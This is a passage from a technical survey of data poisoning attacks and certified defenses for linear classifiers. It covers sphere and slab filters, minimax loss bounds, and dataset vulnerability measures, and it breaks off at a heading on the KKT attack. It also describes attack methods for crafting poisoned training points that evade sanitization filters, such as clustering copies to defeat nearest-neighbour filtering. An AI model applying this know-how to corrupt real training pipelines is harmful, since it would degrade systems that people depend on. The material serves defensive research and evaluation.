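Replacing test loss with clean training loss fails if the model overfits. An attacker might find poison that raises the test loss but leaves the clean training loss low, and the certificate would miss it. Limiting the size of the weights prevents this if there are enough data. Suppose that ‖θ‖ is at most ρ and that every point lies within R of the origin. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two losses then differ by no more than

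ρR × (2/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)))

With 95% confidence, this is about 0.028ρR for the 13,007 images in MNIST-1-7. To keep the difference below 0.1, ρR must be under about 3.5. Dogfish has only 1,800 images, so ρR must be under 1.3, which barely allows any point to reach the margin of 1 needed for zero hinge loss. The formula covers the worst case, and the actual difference is often much smaller, but it shows that overfitting is a greater concern on Dogfish.

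The clean loss plus the loss on the poisoned points is always an upper bound on the clean loss, because the hinge loss is never negative. But this bound also includes errors on the attacker's points, which do the defender no harm. The excess is small if the trained model fits the poisoned points well and can be large if it doesn't.

Keeping all the clean points is a reasonable approximation only if the filter does not remove the important ones. Steinhardt and colleagues call their bounds approximate because of this approximation and the one about test loss.

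### The minimax loss and its upper bound

Write L(θ; S) for the sum of the hinge losses over a set of points S. The three approximations lead to a quantity called the minimax loss:

M = max over D_p ⊆ F of min over θ of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

Here the attacker chooses εn accepted points, and the defender then chooses the weights that give the lowest total loss. Every misclassified point has a hinge loss of at least 1, so a bound on the average hinge loss also bounds the error rate. For example, if M is 0.07, the clean training error is at most 7%. Setting all the weights to zero gives every point a loss of 1, so M cannot exceed 1 + ε, and a value of 1 or more guarantees nothing about the error rate.

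M is still hard to compute because the attacker chooses all the points together. With a 30% budget on MNIST-1-7, that means choosing 3,902 points with 784 features each, or about 3 million numbers. Steinhardt and colleagues simplify the problem by reversing the order of play, so that the defender commits to θ first and the attacker responds. Moving second can only help the attacker, so the result is at least as large as M:

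M ≤ min over θ of max over D_p ⊆ F of (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p)

Once θ is fixed, each poisoned point adds its own loss independently of the others. The attacker's best response is to put all εn points at the accepted location with the highest loss. The right-hand side is therefore the minimum over θ of

U(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε × (largest ℓ(θ; x, y) for any (x, y) in F)

U(θ) is at least M for every permitted θ, so a researcher can stop the search at any time and still have a valid bound. A θ with a lower U(θ) gives a tighter bound. U is convex in θ whatever the shape of F, because the maximum of a set of convex functions is convex.

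Swapping the minimum and the maximum can make a bound much looser in other problems. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) studies the regression models inside learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. It attributes part of the looseness of its upper bound to this swap. For the 2017 certificate, the algorithm described below measures how much the swap could have loosened the bound.

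### Finding the worst accepted point

Evaluating U(θ) means finding the accepted point with the highest loss, using the quadratic program mentioned earlier. For each label y, it is:

minimize yθ·x, subject to ‖x − μ_y‖² ≤ r_y² and |(x − μ_y)·(μ_y − μ_−y)| ≤ s_y

With no other limits on x, the solution has a simple formula. Let D be the distance between the centroids. Let a be the size of the part of θ that lies along the centroid line, and b the size of the part at right angles to it. The worst point lies a distance t from μ_y along the line and √(r_y² − t²) at right angles to it, both in the directions that reduce the margin. Its loss is

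max(0, 1 − yθ·μ_y + ta + b√(r_y² − t²)), where t is the smaller of s_y/D and r_y·a/‖θ‖

With the sphere alone, the attacker would move directly against the weights, which gives t = r_y·a/‖θ‖. The slab caps t at s_y/D. In the earlier two-dimensional example with θ = (1, 1), the sphere alone would allow t = 2.47, but the slab limits it to 2, and the loss is 3.87.

Steinhardt and colleagues ignored the limits on pixel values for their image datasets and dropped the whole-number requirement when computing the bounds for text. Both choices enlarge F, so U remains a valid bound but may be looser. For text, the worst point may have fractional values and so be impossible to submit as an e-mail or review, so they had to compute those attacks separately with an approximate integer solver or by rounding.

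### The online algorithm

To find a θ with a low U(θ), Steinhardt and colleagues use an online learning algorithm, which updates its weights after each new point. It starts with all the weights at zero and repeats four steps εn times:

1. Find the accepted point with the highest loss under the current weights.
2. Compute U for the current weights, and record it if it is the lowest so far.
3. Add the point to the attack.
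4. Update the weights to reduce the average clean loss plus ε times the loss on the new point.

The update must also keep ‖θ‖ within ρ. The algorithm stores the running sum z of the negative gradients and sets θ = z/λ. The divisor λ starts at 1/η, where η is the step size, and increases whenever ‖θ‖ would otherwise exceed ρ.

The algorithm returns the lowest recorded value, U*, and a list of εn poisoned points. On MNIST-1-7 with a 30% budget, it runs for 3,902 rounds. Each round chooses a point that targets the current weights, including any changes caused by earlier poisoned points. The full list is therefore a plausible attack on a model trained with all the points at once.

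### Why the attack nearly reaches the bound

The guarantee for the attack depends on regret, which measures how much worse a series of choices did than the best single choice in hindsight. Let θ_t be the weights at the start of round t, and (x_t, y_t) the point found in that round. The loss in that round is

f_t(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε ℓ(θ; x_t, y_t)

and the regret after T rounds is

Regret(T) = (sum of f_t(θ_t) over all rounds) − min over θ of (sum of f_t(θ) over all rounds)

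The value f_t(θ_t) equals U(θ_t) because (x_t, y_t) is the worst accepted point for θ_t. Dividing the first sum by T therefore gives the average of the values of U the algorithm computed.

The second sum corresponds to the defender training on the attack. With T = εn, averaging f_t(θ) over the rounds gives (1/n) L(θ; D_c ∪ D_p), where D_p is the list of points the algorithm found. Its minimum over θ, denoted A, is the total loss of the model the defender would train. The average of U therefore exceeds A by the average regret, Regret(εn)/(εn).

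U* cannot exceed the average of U. A cannot exceed M either, because it comes from one particular attack and M is the maximum over all of them. Together, these facts give

A ≤ M ≤ U* ≤ A + Regret(εn)/(εn)

The regret bound in the 2017 paper implies that, with a suitable step size, this algorithm's average regret is at most ρG/√T, where G is the length of the largest gradient. This limit is 0.136ρG for the 54 rounds of a 3% attack on Dogfish and 0.016ρG for the 3,902 rounds on MNIST-1-7, so the guarantee is weakest for small datasets and small budgets. A researcher can also compute U* − A directly instead of relying on this limit.

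A small gap means the attack nearly maximizes M, but M includes the loss on the poison itself, so the attack may do much less damage on clean data than the certificate allows.

### A worked certificate

The earlier two-dimensional example shows how large this difference can be. Suppose there are 100 clean points, 50 at (2, 0) with label + and 50 at (−2, 0) with label −. The radius is 3.5, the slab threshold is 8 and the budget is 0.3, which allows 30 poisoned points. The weights must satisfy ‖θ‖ ≤ 1.

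The origin is 2 units from each centroid and has a slab score of 8, so both filters accept it with either label. Its margin is zero for any weights, so its hinge loss is always 1 and U(θ) cannot fall below 0.3. With θ = (0.5, 0), every clean point has a margin of 1 and no loss. No accepted point has a higher loss than the origin under these weights, because the slab filter accepts + points only at or to the right of zero and − points only at or to the left. U(θ) therefore reaches its minimum of 0.3 at these weights.

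The algorithm finds this value almost immediately. At θ = (0, 0), every accepted point has a loss of 1, so U is 1.3 and all accepted points are equally good choices for the poisoned point. Suppose the algorithm picks the origin. The clean points push the weights in the direction (2, 0), and a step size of 0.25 moves the weights to (0.5, 0), where U is 0.3. If the algorithm keeps choosing the origin, the weights stay at (0.5, 0) for the remaining rounds.

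The attack is then 30 copies of the origin, and the lowest total loss on the combined data is also 0.3, so the attack matches the bound exactly. The average of U over the 30 rounds is 0.333, so the average regret is 0.033. The theorem allows the average regret to be larger than the actual gap, which is zero here.

But under this attack, the model with θ = (0.5, 0) still classifies all the clean points correctly with zero loss, and no other attack that passes both filters can raise that loss. As long as the clean points have any loss, they push the first weight up with strength 2. The poison cannot push that weight down, and it can push the second weight with strength at most 1.05 (0.3 × 3.5). The trained model's first weight therefore always reaches at least 0.5, which gives the clean points zero loss.

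The certificate of 0.3 consists entirely of the loss on the poison. The other approximations are exact in this example, since new clean data would lie at the same two locations and the filters discard no clean points.

With a threshold of 4, the slab accepts + points only if their first coordinate is between 1 and 3. The weights θ = (1, 0) then give every accepted point a margin of at least 1, and the bound falls to zero. The table includes two other cases with the same radius, budget and weight limit.

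| Filter | First coordinate of accepted + points | Best weights | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere alone | −1.5 to 5.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.525 |
| Sphere and slab, s = 8 | 0 to 4 | (0.5, 0) | 0.3 |
| Sphere and slab, s = 6 | 0.5 to 3.5 | (1, 0) | 0.15 |
| Sphere and slab, s = 4 | 1 to 3 | (1, 0) | 0 |

The worst loss on clean data is zero in all four cases. Even with the sphere alone, the poison can push the first weight down with a strength of only 0.45, too little to overcome the clean points. The certificate ranks the filters differently even though they protect this classifier equally well.

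The bound also depends on the weight limit. With s = 6, the weights (2, 0) would give a bound of zero, but they exceed the limit. If the defender raised the limit enough, any slab that stopped short of the origin could give a bound of zero. This resembles the condition that Wang and colleagues found for classifiers that update after each example. But a larger limit also allows a bigger difference between training and test loss.

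A smaller feasible set can never increase U, so making the filter stricter never worsens the certificate. A filter that rejected every possible point would have a certificate equal to the clean training loss, but it would leave the defender with no data to train on. A defender should therefore not use the certificate alone to set the thresholds.

### When the certificate applies

The bound requires a convex loss. With a non-convex loss, such as a neural network's, an attacker could lead training into a poor local minimum, and the defender's loss could then exceed the bound. For convex losses the method is fairly general, since Steinhardt and colleagues note that it mainly needs an efficient way to find the worst accepted point. For both SVMs and logistic regression, this means maximizing a linear function over F.

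The proof that the attack nearly reaches the bound requires a fixed filter. With a data-dependent filter, each attack changes F, and a mixture of two attacks may fail the filter even if each passes it alone. Steinhardt and colleagues can still compute bounds with semidefinite programming, a more general form of convex optimization, but the attack is not guaranteed to come close to the bound. Koh and colleagues left open whether the framework could include other defenses, such as the loss filter, and whether their improvements to the attack could also tighten the upper bound.

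Computing U also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues offer the method only for the design stage, and explicitly not as a guarantee for a deployed model.

### Bounds for a single decision

The certificate also covers only average loss. Gupta and colleagues instead study the prediction for a single test point, using the attacker described earlier who can change only training labels. They define robustness as the smallest number of label changes that lets some linear classifier fit all the resulting training labels and give the test point the label the attacker wants.

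They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so an efficient exact method for large datasets is unlikely. Instead, they compute a lower and an upper bound. For the lower bound, they split the training set into small parts, find the exact minimum for each part, and add the results. This is valid because any set of changes that works for the whole dataset must also work within each part. For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count how many original training points it misclassifies.

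The bounds are often far apart. On Census Income, which has 80,136 training points, the average lower bound was 87 label changes and the average upper bound was 2,542. The median lower bound was zero, so the method guaranteed nothing for at least half of the test points. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the averages were 0.03 and 10.8.

Even a high lower bound applies only to a classifier that fits all the training labels. An SVM trained on overlapping classes usually misclassifies some training points, so an attacker might change its decision with fewer label changes than the bound. The method also involves no filter, so it does not help a defender choose a radius or a slab width.

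### Later certificates for linear models

The certificate most closely related to a filtered linear model covers attackers who adapt during training. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study a model that updates after every example. Each example is poisoned with a fixed probability, and the attacker sees the current weights before choosing the poison from a fixed set. They note that this set can represent the limits outlier detection imposes, so in principle it could be the region that an oracle sphere and slab accept.

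Their bound applies to the attacker's average success over a long run. Like U(θ), it comes from duality and has a part that the researcher can choose freely, in this case a function that assigns a score to each possible set of weights. Any such function gives a valid bound, but some give tighter bounds than others. Bose and colleagues derive computable bounds for linear classifiers that use regularization or added noise as a defense. They also use the bounds to choose the learning algorithm's settings, balancing accuracy on clean data against the worst case.

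Another approach leaves out the loss on the poison. Steinhardt and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that maximizing the defender's loss directly gives a two-level optimization that is intractable in general. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, attempt this for logistic regression without a filter. They maximize the loss on the clean training points alone, while requiring the weights to be optimal for the poisoned dataset. They rewrite the problem so that the only non-convex parts are products of two variables, which lets a general-purpose solver search for the worst attack and an upper bound at the same time.

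The experiments used eight datasets and budgets from 5% to 20%, with an hour allowed for each run. None of the 128 runs proved that an attack was optimal. With the new formulation, the upper bounds were between 4% and 78% above the best attack found. Even a small gap may not be reassuring. On Spambase with a 5% budget, the gap was 6%, but the bound on the loss was about 0.70 per clean e-mail, close to the 0.69 loss of a model that gives every e-mail a 50% chance of being spam.

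Costa and colleagues only require each feature to be between 0 and 1. Fixed sphere and slab limits would remain convex in their reformulated problem, so adding them would probably not create new non-convex terms. The result would show how much of the 2017 bound comes from the loss on the poison, at least for small datasets.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, go further and bound the number of test errors. They put the changes to the data, every training step and the final predictions into one optimization problem. If the solver finishes, it returns the exact worst attack. If it runs out of time, it returns a valid bound. The attacker can change existing points or replace them with others from a specified region, which could be the region that an oracle filter accepts.

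The guarantee applies only to one set of initial weights and one order of the training data, and the computation is feasible only for very small problems. Sosnin and colleagues trained a linear SVM on Halfmoons, an artificial dataset with 100 training points and nine features after preprocessing. Within a one-hour limit, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when the attacker changed five labels or fewer. By comparison, a 3% attack on IMDB adds 750 points, each with 89,527 features.

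## Attack budgets withstood when the clean centroids are known

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their algorithm on all four datasets to test how much poison the oracle filters could withstand. The defender trained an SVM and used the sphere and slab together, with centroids that the attacker could not move. The table lists the errors their attacks produced separately from the errors the certificate allows.

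| Dataset | Budget | Clean test error | Highest test error achieved | Certified bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | up to 30% | about 1% | no more than 4% | 7% |
| Dogfish | up to 30% | about 1% | no more than 4% | 10% |
| IMDB | 3% | 12% | 23% | well above the attack |

The achieved errors come from particular attacks, so a better attack could cause higher errors. The certified bounds cover every attack within the budget, subject to the approximations behind the certificate.

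On MNIST-1-7, 3,902 poisoned images raised the error by about 3 percentage points, while 750 poisoned reviews raised it by 11 points on IMDB. Suya and colleagues call an attack effective if the rise in error exceeds the budget. By that standard, the 30% attacks on the image datasets were ineffective, but the attack on IMDB was effective because the error rose by almost four times the budget.

On the two image datasets, the upper bounds on loss under attack are about twice the SVM's loss before any attack. The SVM's average hinge loss on clean test data was 0.03 on MNIST-1-7 and 0.05 on Dogfish. The bounds are 0.07 and 0.10, so poisoning could add up to about 0.04 and 0.05.

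In the two-dimensional example of a certificate, the whole bound came from loss on the poisoned points. On the image datasets, except at small budgets, the trained SVM fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so nearly all the loss in the bound came from clean points. Steinhardt and colleagues think this is because an SVM can fit any point that passes the filter without getting much worse on the rest of the data. They also report, without giving numbers, that training on all the clean points seemed to give similar results to training only on those that pass the filter.

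On MNIST-1-7, the algorithm put most of the poison near a single point on the boundary of the feasible set, all with the same label, although it could have spread the poison out. This point may not be a valid image because the calculation ignored the limits on pixel values.

The Dogfish bound is less reliable as a limit on test error, because Dogfish has few images and many features. Suya and colleagues found that, without a filter, an attack with a 3% budget could raise the test error to 31.8% but the error on the clean training images to only 6.5%. A certificate based on training loss would not reflect most of that damage. A filter makes such attacks harder but does not make them impossible.

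### Label flipping and gradient ascent

Steinhardt and colleagues compared their attack with two simpler ones. The label-flipping attack copies clean points, gives them the opposite label and keeps only the copies that pass the filter. The gradient attack moves the poisoned points step by step in the direction that most increases the test loss, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2012. Both produced lower test loss, test error and training loss than the new attack.

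They say only that label flipping seemed too weak, but the shape of the feasible set suggests why. The flipped copies that pass the filter tend to lie between the classes, where a wrong label causes only a moderate loss. The attacker also has to reuse existing points, and there may be none near the part of the feasible set's boundary where the loss is highest.

The gradient attack can reach the same locations as the new attack, but it appeared to get stuck in local optima. The test loss is not convex in the poisoned points' positions, even though the hinge loss is convex in the classifier's weights, because moving a point also changes the trained model. For example, a poisoned point that the SVM already fits with a margin above 1 has no effect on the weights, so moving it slightly doesn't change the test loss and the gradient is zero. The 2017 algorithm avoids this problem by searching the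 whole feasible set for the worst point in every round.

A weak result from gradient ascent is therefore poor evidence that a filter works. If Steinhardt and colleagues had tried only these two attacks, the oracle filters would have looked stronger than they are.

### Whole-number word counts

On text, a valid poisoned point must have whole-number word counts. This restriction leaves a wide gap between the certified bound and the attack.

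Suppose there are 10,000 words, each with a weight of 1, and the sphere has a radius of 10 around a centroid close to zero. If fractional word counts are allowed, the attacker can include 0.1 of every word, which gives a point 10 units from the centroid with a weighted total of 1,000. With whole-number counts, the best the attacker can do is use 100 different words once each, which gives a point at the same distance with a total of 100. A bound that allows fractions would therefore overstate by a factor of ten how far a real document could push the classifier.

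Rounding the fractional point doesn't solve the attacker's problem. If the attacker rounds each 0.1 up to 1 with 10% probability and down to 0 otherwise, the document will contain about 1,000 words and the weighted total will still be about 1,000. But the document will be about 32 units from the centroid, so the sphere defense will reject it. To get back inside the sphere, the attacker has to give up much of the weighted total.

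Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractional word counts when computing the upper bounds but required whole numbers in the attacks. For Enron, they used the commercial solver Gurobi to find approximately optimal e-mails. IMDB was too large for this, so they randomly rounded the fractional counts in its reviews. Either method can miss the best attack. The gap between the bound and the attack may therefore exist both because the bound is too high and because the attack is too weak.

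For Enron, they plot the bound and the attack's loss and describe the dataset as significantly easier to attack than the image datasets, but they don't give the poisoned classifier's error rate in the text. Suya and colleagues later reported that, with the sphere and slab in place, a 3% budget raised the error on Enron from 3.2% to 28.8%.

Label flipping failed on text as it had on images, and the gradient attack does not apply to whole-number features because it relies on moving points by small amounts. The 23% error on IMDB is therefore best read as a lower bound on the worst-case error. Later attacks with the same budget caused higher error, although against looser filters.

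### Separation and room for the attacker

Steinhardt and colleagues explain the difference between MNIST-1-7 and IMDB with plots of the two feasible sets. The 1s and 7s form well-separated groups, and the filters leave little space where a poisoned point could do harm. The IMDB centroids are close together compared with the space the filters allow. They attribute this to the many irrelevant words.

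A dataset with many features is not necessarily vulnerable. Dogfish has more features than training images, yet the 2017 attacks did little damage there. Vulnerability depends on how far the filter lets a point move in the directions the classifier uses, relative to the distance between the classes in those directions. Adding an irrelevant word as a feature gives the attacker more room without moving the classes apart, while adding a useful feature can also increase the distance between them.

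Suya and colleagues turned this idea into three measurements. They multiply every point x by the weights w of a classifier trained on clean data, which reduces the point to a single number w·x, and then calculate:

- Separability (Sep): the difference between the average of w·x in one class and its average in the other.
- Standard deviation (SD): the square root of the variance of w·x within the classes, averaged according to class size.
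- Constraint size (Size): the highest value of w·x for any permitted poisoned point, minus the lowest.

Multiplying all the weights by 10 would multiply Sep, SD and Size by 10 without changing any prediction, so datasets are compared using the ratios Sep/SD and Sep/Size. A high Sep/SD means the classes barely overlap, and a high Sep/Size means the attacker has little room to place poisoned points compared with the distance between the classes.

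### What the theorems establish

Their main theorem gives the best attack in a case with one feature. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ. The classifier's weight can only be +1 or −1, but its bias can take any value. The attacker can place points anywhere from −u to u.

If the + class lies to the right, the best attack then needs only two locations, −u with label + and u with label −. If enough poison is placed far enough out, the weight changes sign and the classifier's error goes from p to 1 − p. Otherwise, the poison only shifts the boundary, by a distance that depends on the budget and the clean data but not on u.

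Suppose the classes are centered at −2 and 2, σ is 1 and the budget is 3%. The clean error is 2.3%. Shifting the boundary raises it to only 2.4%, while reversing the weight would raise it to 97.7%. Under the theorem's condition, reversing the weight requires u to be at least 96, which is 48 times as far from the origin as the class centers. If the classes are centered at −1 and 1, u only has to be about 53. With the original centers and a 30% budget, it has to be about 9. A filter that keeps the poison closer to the origin than the required u prevents the reversal. The attacker can then only shift the boundary, which raises the error to about 12% with the original centers and a 30% budget.

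The case is artificial because a real SVM can change its weights gradually, and Suya and colleagues leave that version for future work. Their theorem for any number of features gives only an upper bound. For the hinge loss, it is

Test error under the best attack ≤ clean loss + ε × (1 + Size)

This bound is closely related to U(θ), the bound in the 2017 certificate, evaluated at the clean classifier's weights, but with a simpler expression based on Size in place of the worst loss on a poisoned point. Well-separated, compact classes reduce the first term, and a small permitted region reduces the second. But a high upper bound does not prove that a damaging attack exists, so the theorem cannot show that a dataset is vulnerable.

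### Measurements on the benchmark datasets

To measure how vulnerable each dataset is, Suya and colleagues ran four attacks with a 3% budget against an SVM without a filter. The attacks usually did similar damage on the same dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. The table shows the largest increase for each dataset, along with results for another pair of digits and for Adult, a census dataset.

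| Dataset | Increase in error (percentage points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| IMDB | not run | 2.57 | 0.002 |

The attacks were too slow to run on IMDB, so Suya and colleagues used the increase in error that Koh and colleagues reported for attacks that had to evade filters. On the other datasets, the ratios are largely consistent with the damage. IMDB has by far the lowest Sep/Size, which supports the 2017 claim that the attacker has too much room there. Relative to their spread, IMDB's classes are farther apart than Enron's, so overlap between the classes explains more of the problem on Enron than on IMDB.

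The clean error rate is a poor predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. After Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron e-mails closest to the decision boundary, the clean error fell from 2.9% to 0.2%, but the attacks still raised the error by 33.1 percentage points. On the Adult dataset, the clean error is 21.5%, but the attacks raised it by only 3.2 points.

Adult also shows a weakness in the table's measurements, which include only test points that the clean classifier gets right. Including the other points lowers Adult's Sep/SD from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's. Suya and colleagues reasonably argue that correctly classified points are the relevant ones when measuring new errors, but the pattern across so few datasets depends partly on this choice.

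They claim only a correlation between the ratios and the damage, but they also ran two experiments that changed MNIST-1-7 directly. In one, they let the attacker use pixel values up to 10 instead of 1 and kept the clean data the same. Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.02, and the increase in error rose from 2.4 to 15.6 percentage points. This is fairly direct evidence that giving the attacker a wider range of pixel values causes more damage.

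In the other experiment, they replaced images far from the boundary with copies of images close to it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the error added by poisoning rose to 8.1 points. Sep/Size also fell, to 0.12, so the attacker's extra room may explain part of the rise. But when the pixel experiment reduced Sep/Size to 0.12, poisoning added only 3.6 points. The lower Sep/SD therefore probably caused much of the difference.

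### What the filters changed

Suya and colleagues also measured the effect of adding the sphere and slab. They used a 3% budget for two of the three datasets and 10% for MNIST-1-7, where a 3% attack did little damage even without a filter.

| Dataset | Increase in error without filters | Increase in error with filters | Sep/Size without filters | Sep/Size with filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
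| Dogfish | 8.7 | 4.3 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Enron | 31.9 | 25.6 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The 8.7 figure for Dogfish without filters may be a total error rate listed as an increase, since it equals the 7.9-point increase reported elsewhere plus the 0.8% clean error. Either way, the filters roughly halved the increase.

On Enron, the filters made Sep/Size eleven times higher but removed only about a fifth of the error that poisoning added. With filters, Enron and Dogfish have almost the same Sep/Size, yet poisoning adds six times as much error on Enron. The obvious difference is Sep/SD, which the filters left unchanged at 1.18 on Enron and 5.14 on Dogfish. This supports the 2017 explanation, with the refinement that limiting where the attacker can place points helps most when the classes are well separated.

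On MNIST-1-7, the filters doubled the error when there was no poison, from 1.2% to 2.4%. After a 10% attack, the total error was still much lower with the filters (3.4%) than without them (8.9%).

The certified benefit is larger on the image datasets. Suya and colleagues computed upper bounds without filters of 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish at a 3% budget. The 2017 bounds with oracle filters were 7% and 10%, with ten times as much poison. The comparison is rough because the bounds without filters also include the penalty on large weights, but that penalty is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

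All the attack results are lower bounds on what an attacker could do. Suya and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best attack never becomes weaker as the budget grows. Several of their attacks on Enron did weaken at higher budgets, so they were not optimal.

If overlap between the classes limits what a filter can do, better features may help more than tighter thresholds. Suya and colleagues tested the effect of better features, without the sphere or slab, by training linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships using features from neural networks of varying quality. Better networks increased both ratios and reduced the damage from poisoning. This was also broadly true when the networks' training data contained no trucks or ships, although the correlation between Sep/SD and the damage weakened from −0.98 to −0.66. The approach assumes the attacker has not poisoned the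 network that supplies the features.

### The claim that the filters are not viable

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) reviewed existing defenses for models that predict a number, such as the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. They did not consider the sphere and slab defenses viable because they fail on IMDB.

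When the clean centroids are known, the certificate for MNIST-1-7 limits the error to 7% for every possible attack with a 30% budget, subject to its approximations. The filters fail on IMDB, so they cannot protect every dataset, but they could still help a defender whose classes are well separated.

Müller and colleagues also describe the sphere as using centroids computed from poisoned data, whereas the 23% error on IMDB occurred with oracle centroids. The IMDB result is therefore more worrying for a real defender, whose centroids are less reliable. However, the MNIST-1-7 certificate does not cover a filter whose centroids the attacker can move. It shows that the sphere and slab rules can be useful, but not that a defender can use them safely in practice.

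A simpler reason to leave the filters out of a study of regression is that both rules need a centroid for each class, and a warfarin dose does not have a class. A defender would first have to divide the doses into groups or design a different rule. Müller and colleagues instead build on Trim, a defense that repeatedly fits the model and keeps the points with the smallest prediction errors.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

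Recent studies have used some of the same data, but with different attacks or classifiers. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (2025) includes IMDB, but represents each review with 768 features from the language model RoBERTa instead of 89,527 word counts. The attacker changes the labels of 5% to 25% of the training reviews, and the SVM can draw curved boundaries. The new features might separate the classes better and limit what an attacker can do, as in the truck and ship experiment, but these results don't show whether a sphere and slab would protect a linear classifier with these features against added reviews.

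*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) includes a linear SVM, alongside logistic regression and random forests, but compares only attacks and leaves stronger defenses for future work. Costa and colleagues use Spambase instead of Enron and apply no filter. None of these results replaces the 2017 oracle figures.

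## Attacks designed to pass the filters at a 3% budget

The oracle filters in the 2017 experiments used clean centroids and were tested against budgets of up to 30%. In 2018, Koh and colleagues studied a more realistic setting. Their defender fitted each filter to the clean and poisoned points together, as a real defender would have to, and removed 5% of each class. Their attacker had a budget of at most 3%, which allows 124 poisoned e-mails on Enron and 750 poisoned reviews on IMDB.

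They tested five filters:

- The sphere filter.
- The slab filter.
- The loss filter, which removes the points with the highest loss.
- A singular-value filter, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in the data and removes points that lie far outside them.
- A nearest-neighbour filter, which removes points that are far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

Each attack was designed to evade every filter, and Koh and colleagues then tested it against each filter separately. They scored the attack by the lowest test error it caused across the filters. A score of 20% means the error was at least 20% whichever filter the defender chose.

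None of the earlier attacks tested could evade the filters. In one, the attacker added copies of test examples to the training set with their labels flipped. This did much less damage than the new attacks, in which the attacker also chooses the features of the poisoned points.

### Optimizing the poison inside the feasible set

The new attacks treat the filter as a limit on where the poison can go. For a budget of ε, the attacker's problem is:

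maximize the test loss of θ̂ over all sets D_p of εn points inside F,

where θ̂ minimizes the regularized training loss on D_c ∪ D_p

The feasible set F depends on the poison, because the defender computes the centroids from the clean and poisoned data together. Koh and colleagues usually computed F from the clean data alone. With a small budget, this causes little error for the sphere and slab. If all 750 poisoned reviews on IMDB have the same label and lie inside the sphere, they can move that class's centroid by at most 5.7% of the radius.

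This approach suits the sphere and slab because the attacker can write down their limits in advance. The poison affects the other three filters more, but the attacker can exploit that by putting many poisoned points in the same place. Six copies of a point defeat the nearest-neighbour filter, because each copy's fifth-nearest neighbour is then at distance zero. The singular-value filter is more likely to count a cluster's direction as normal variation if the cluster is large. Clustering also lowers the poison's loss, which helps it pass the loss filter.

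Clustering the poisoned points does not help an attacker get past the sphere or slab defense. A thousand copies of a point outside the sphere are as far from the centroid as one copy, except that the extra copies may shift the centroid.

### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that concentrating the poison in a few places need not weaken an attack. Their proof assumes that F is fixed, that the part of F for each label is convex, and that the defender trains an SVM or a logistic regression model. If some set of poisoned points inside F leads the defender to learn the weights θ̂, then a set with only two distinct points, one for each label, leads to the same weights and needs no more points in total, counting repeats.

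The proof for an SVM depends on how each point pushes the weights. A point pushes them in the direction yx if its margin is below 1 and has no effect if its margin is above 1. If its margin is exactly 1, the push can be any fraction of yx. The defender's weights settle where the pushes from the clean points, the poison and the penalty on large weights cancel out. The attacker can therefore replace the poison with any points that give the same total push.

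In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose the attacker adds three points labelled + at (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0), and that all three have a margin below 1 under the trained weights. Their total push is (1, 3). Three copies of their average, (1/3, 1), give the same push. The average passes the filters because the region for + points is convex, and its margin is also below 1 because it is the average of the three margins. The attacker can do the same for the − points, so the attack needs only two locations, one for each label.

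The same conclusion holds for logistic regression, but the proof is longer because the strength of each push varies smoothly with the margin. For both models, the theorem may give a fractional number of copies, such as 40.6 of one point and 83.4 of the other, so the attacker has to round.

With a 3% budget on MNIST-1-7, the theorem reduces the attacker's search from 390 points to two. It also means that the attacker can cluster the poison to evade the nearest-neighbour filter without weakening the attack.

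Koh and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around a defender who deletes repeated points by adding a little random noise to each copy. The assumption of a fixed F is a more serious limitation, because merging the poison into two locations changes a data-dependent filter, and the merged points could in principle fail it. Koh and colleagues argue that the change usually favors the attacker. The theorem also does not strictly apply to whole-number word counts, because the average of several valid e-mails may not be a valid e-mail.

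### The influence attack

The influence attack applies a version of the gradient attack described earlier to two poisoned points. If a step takes a point outside F, the attacker moves it back to the closest point inside. This method is called projected gradient ascent.

The difficult part is finding the direction that raises the test loss fastest, because moving a poisoned point x̃ affects the test loss only by changing the trained weights. Write g for the gradient of the test loss with respect to the weights, and H for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The gradient with respect to x̃ is then:

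−gᵀ H⁻¹ (∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x̃)

The last factor measures how the gradient of the point's loss with respect to the weights changes as the point moves. Multiplying by −H⁻¹ converts this into a change in the trained weights, and multiplying by g converts that into a change in test loss.

This formula is a poor guide for the hinge loss, which consists of straight segments and so has zero second derivatives almost everywhere. Koh and colleagues replaced the hinge loss with a smooth curve that closely approximates it. The calculation is still slow with many features, and the attack can get stuck at a local optimum. The attack also has no explicit way to keep the poison's loss low, so evading the loss filter depends on clustering and partly on luck.

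### The KKT attack

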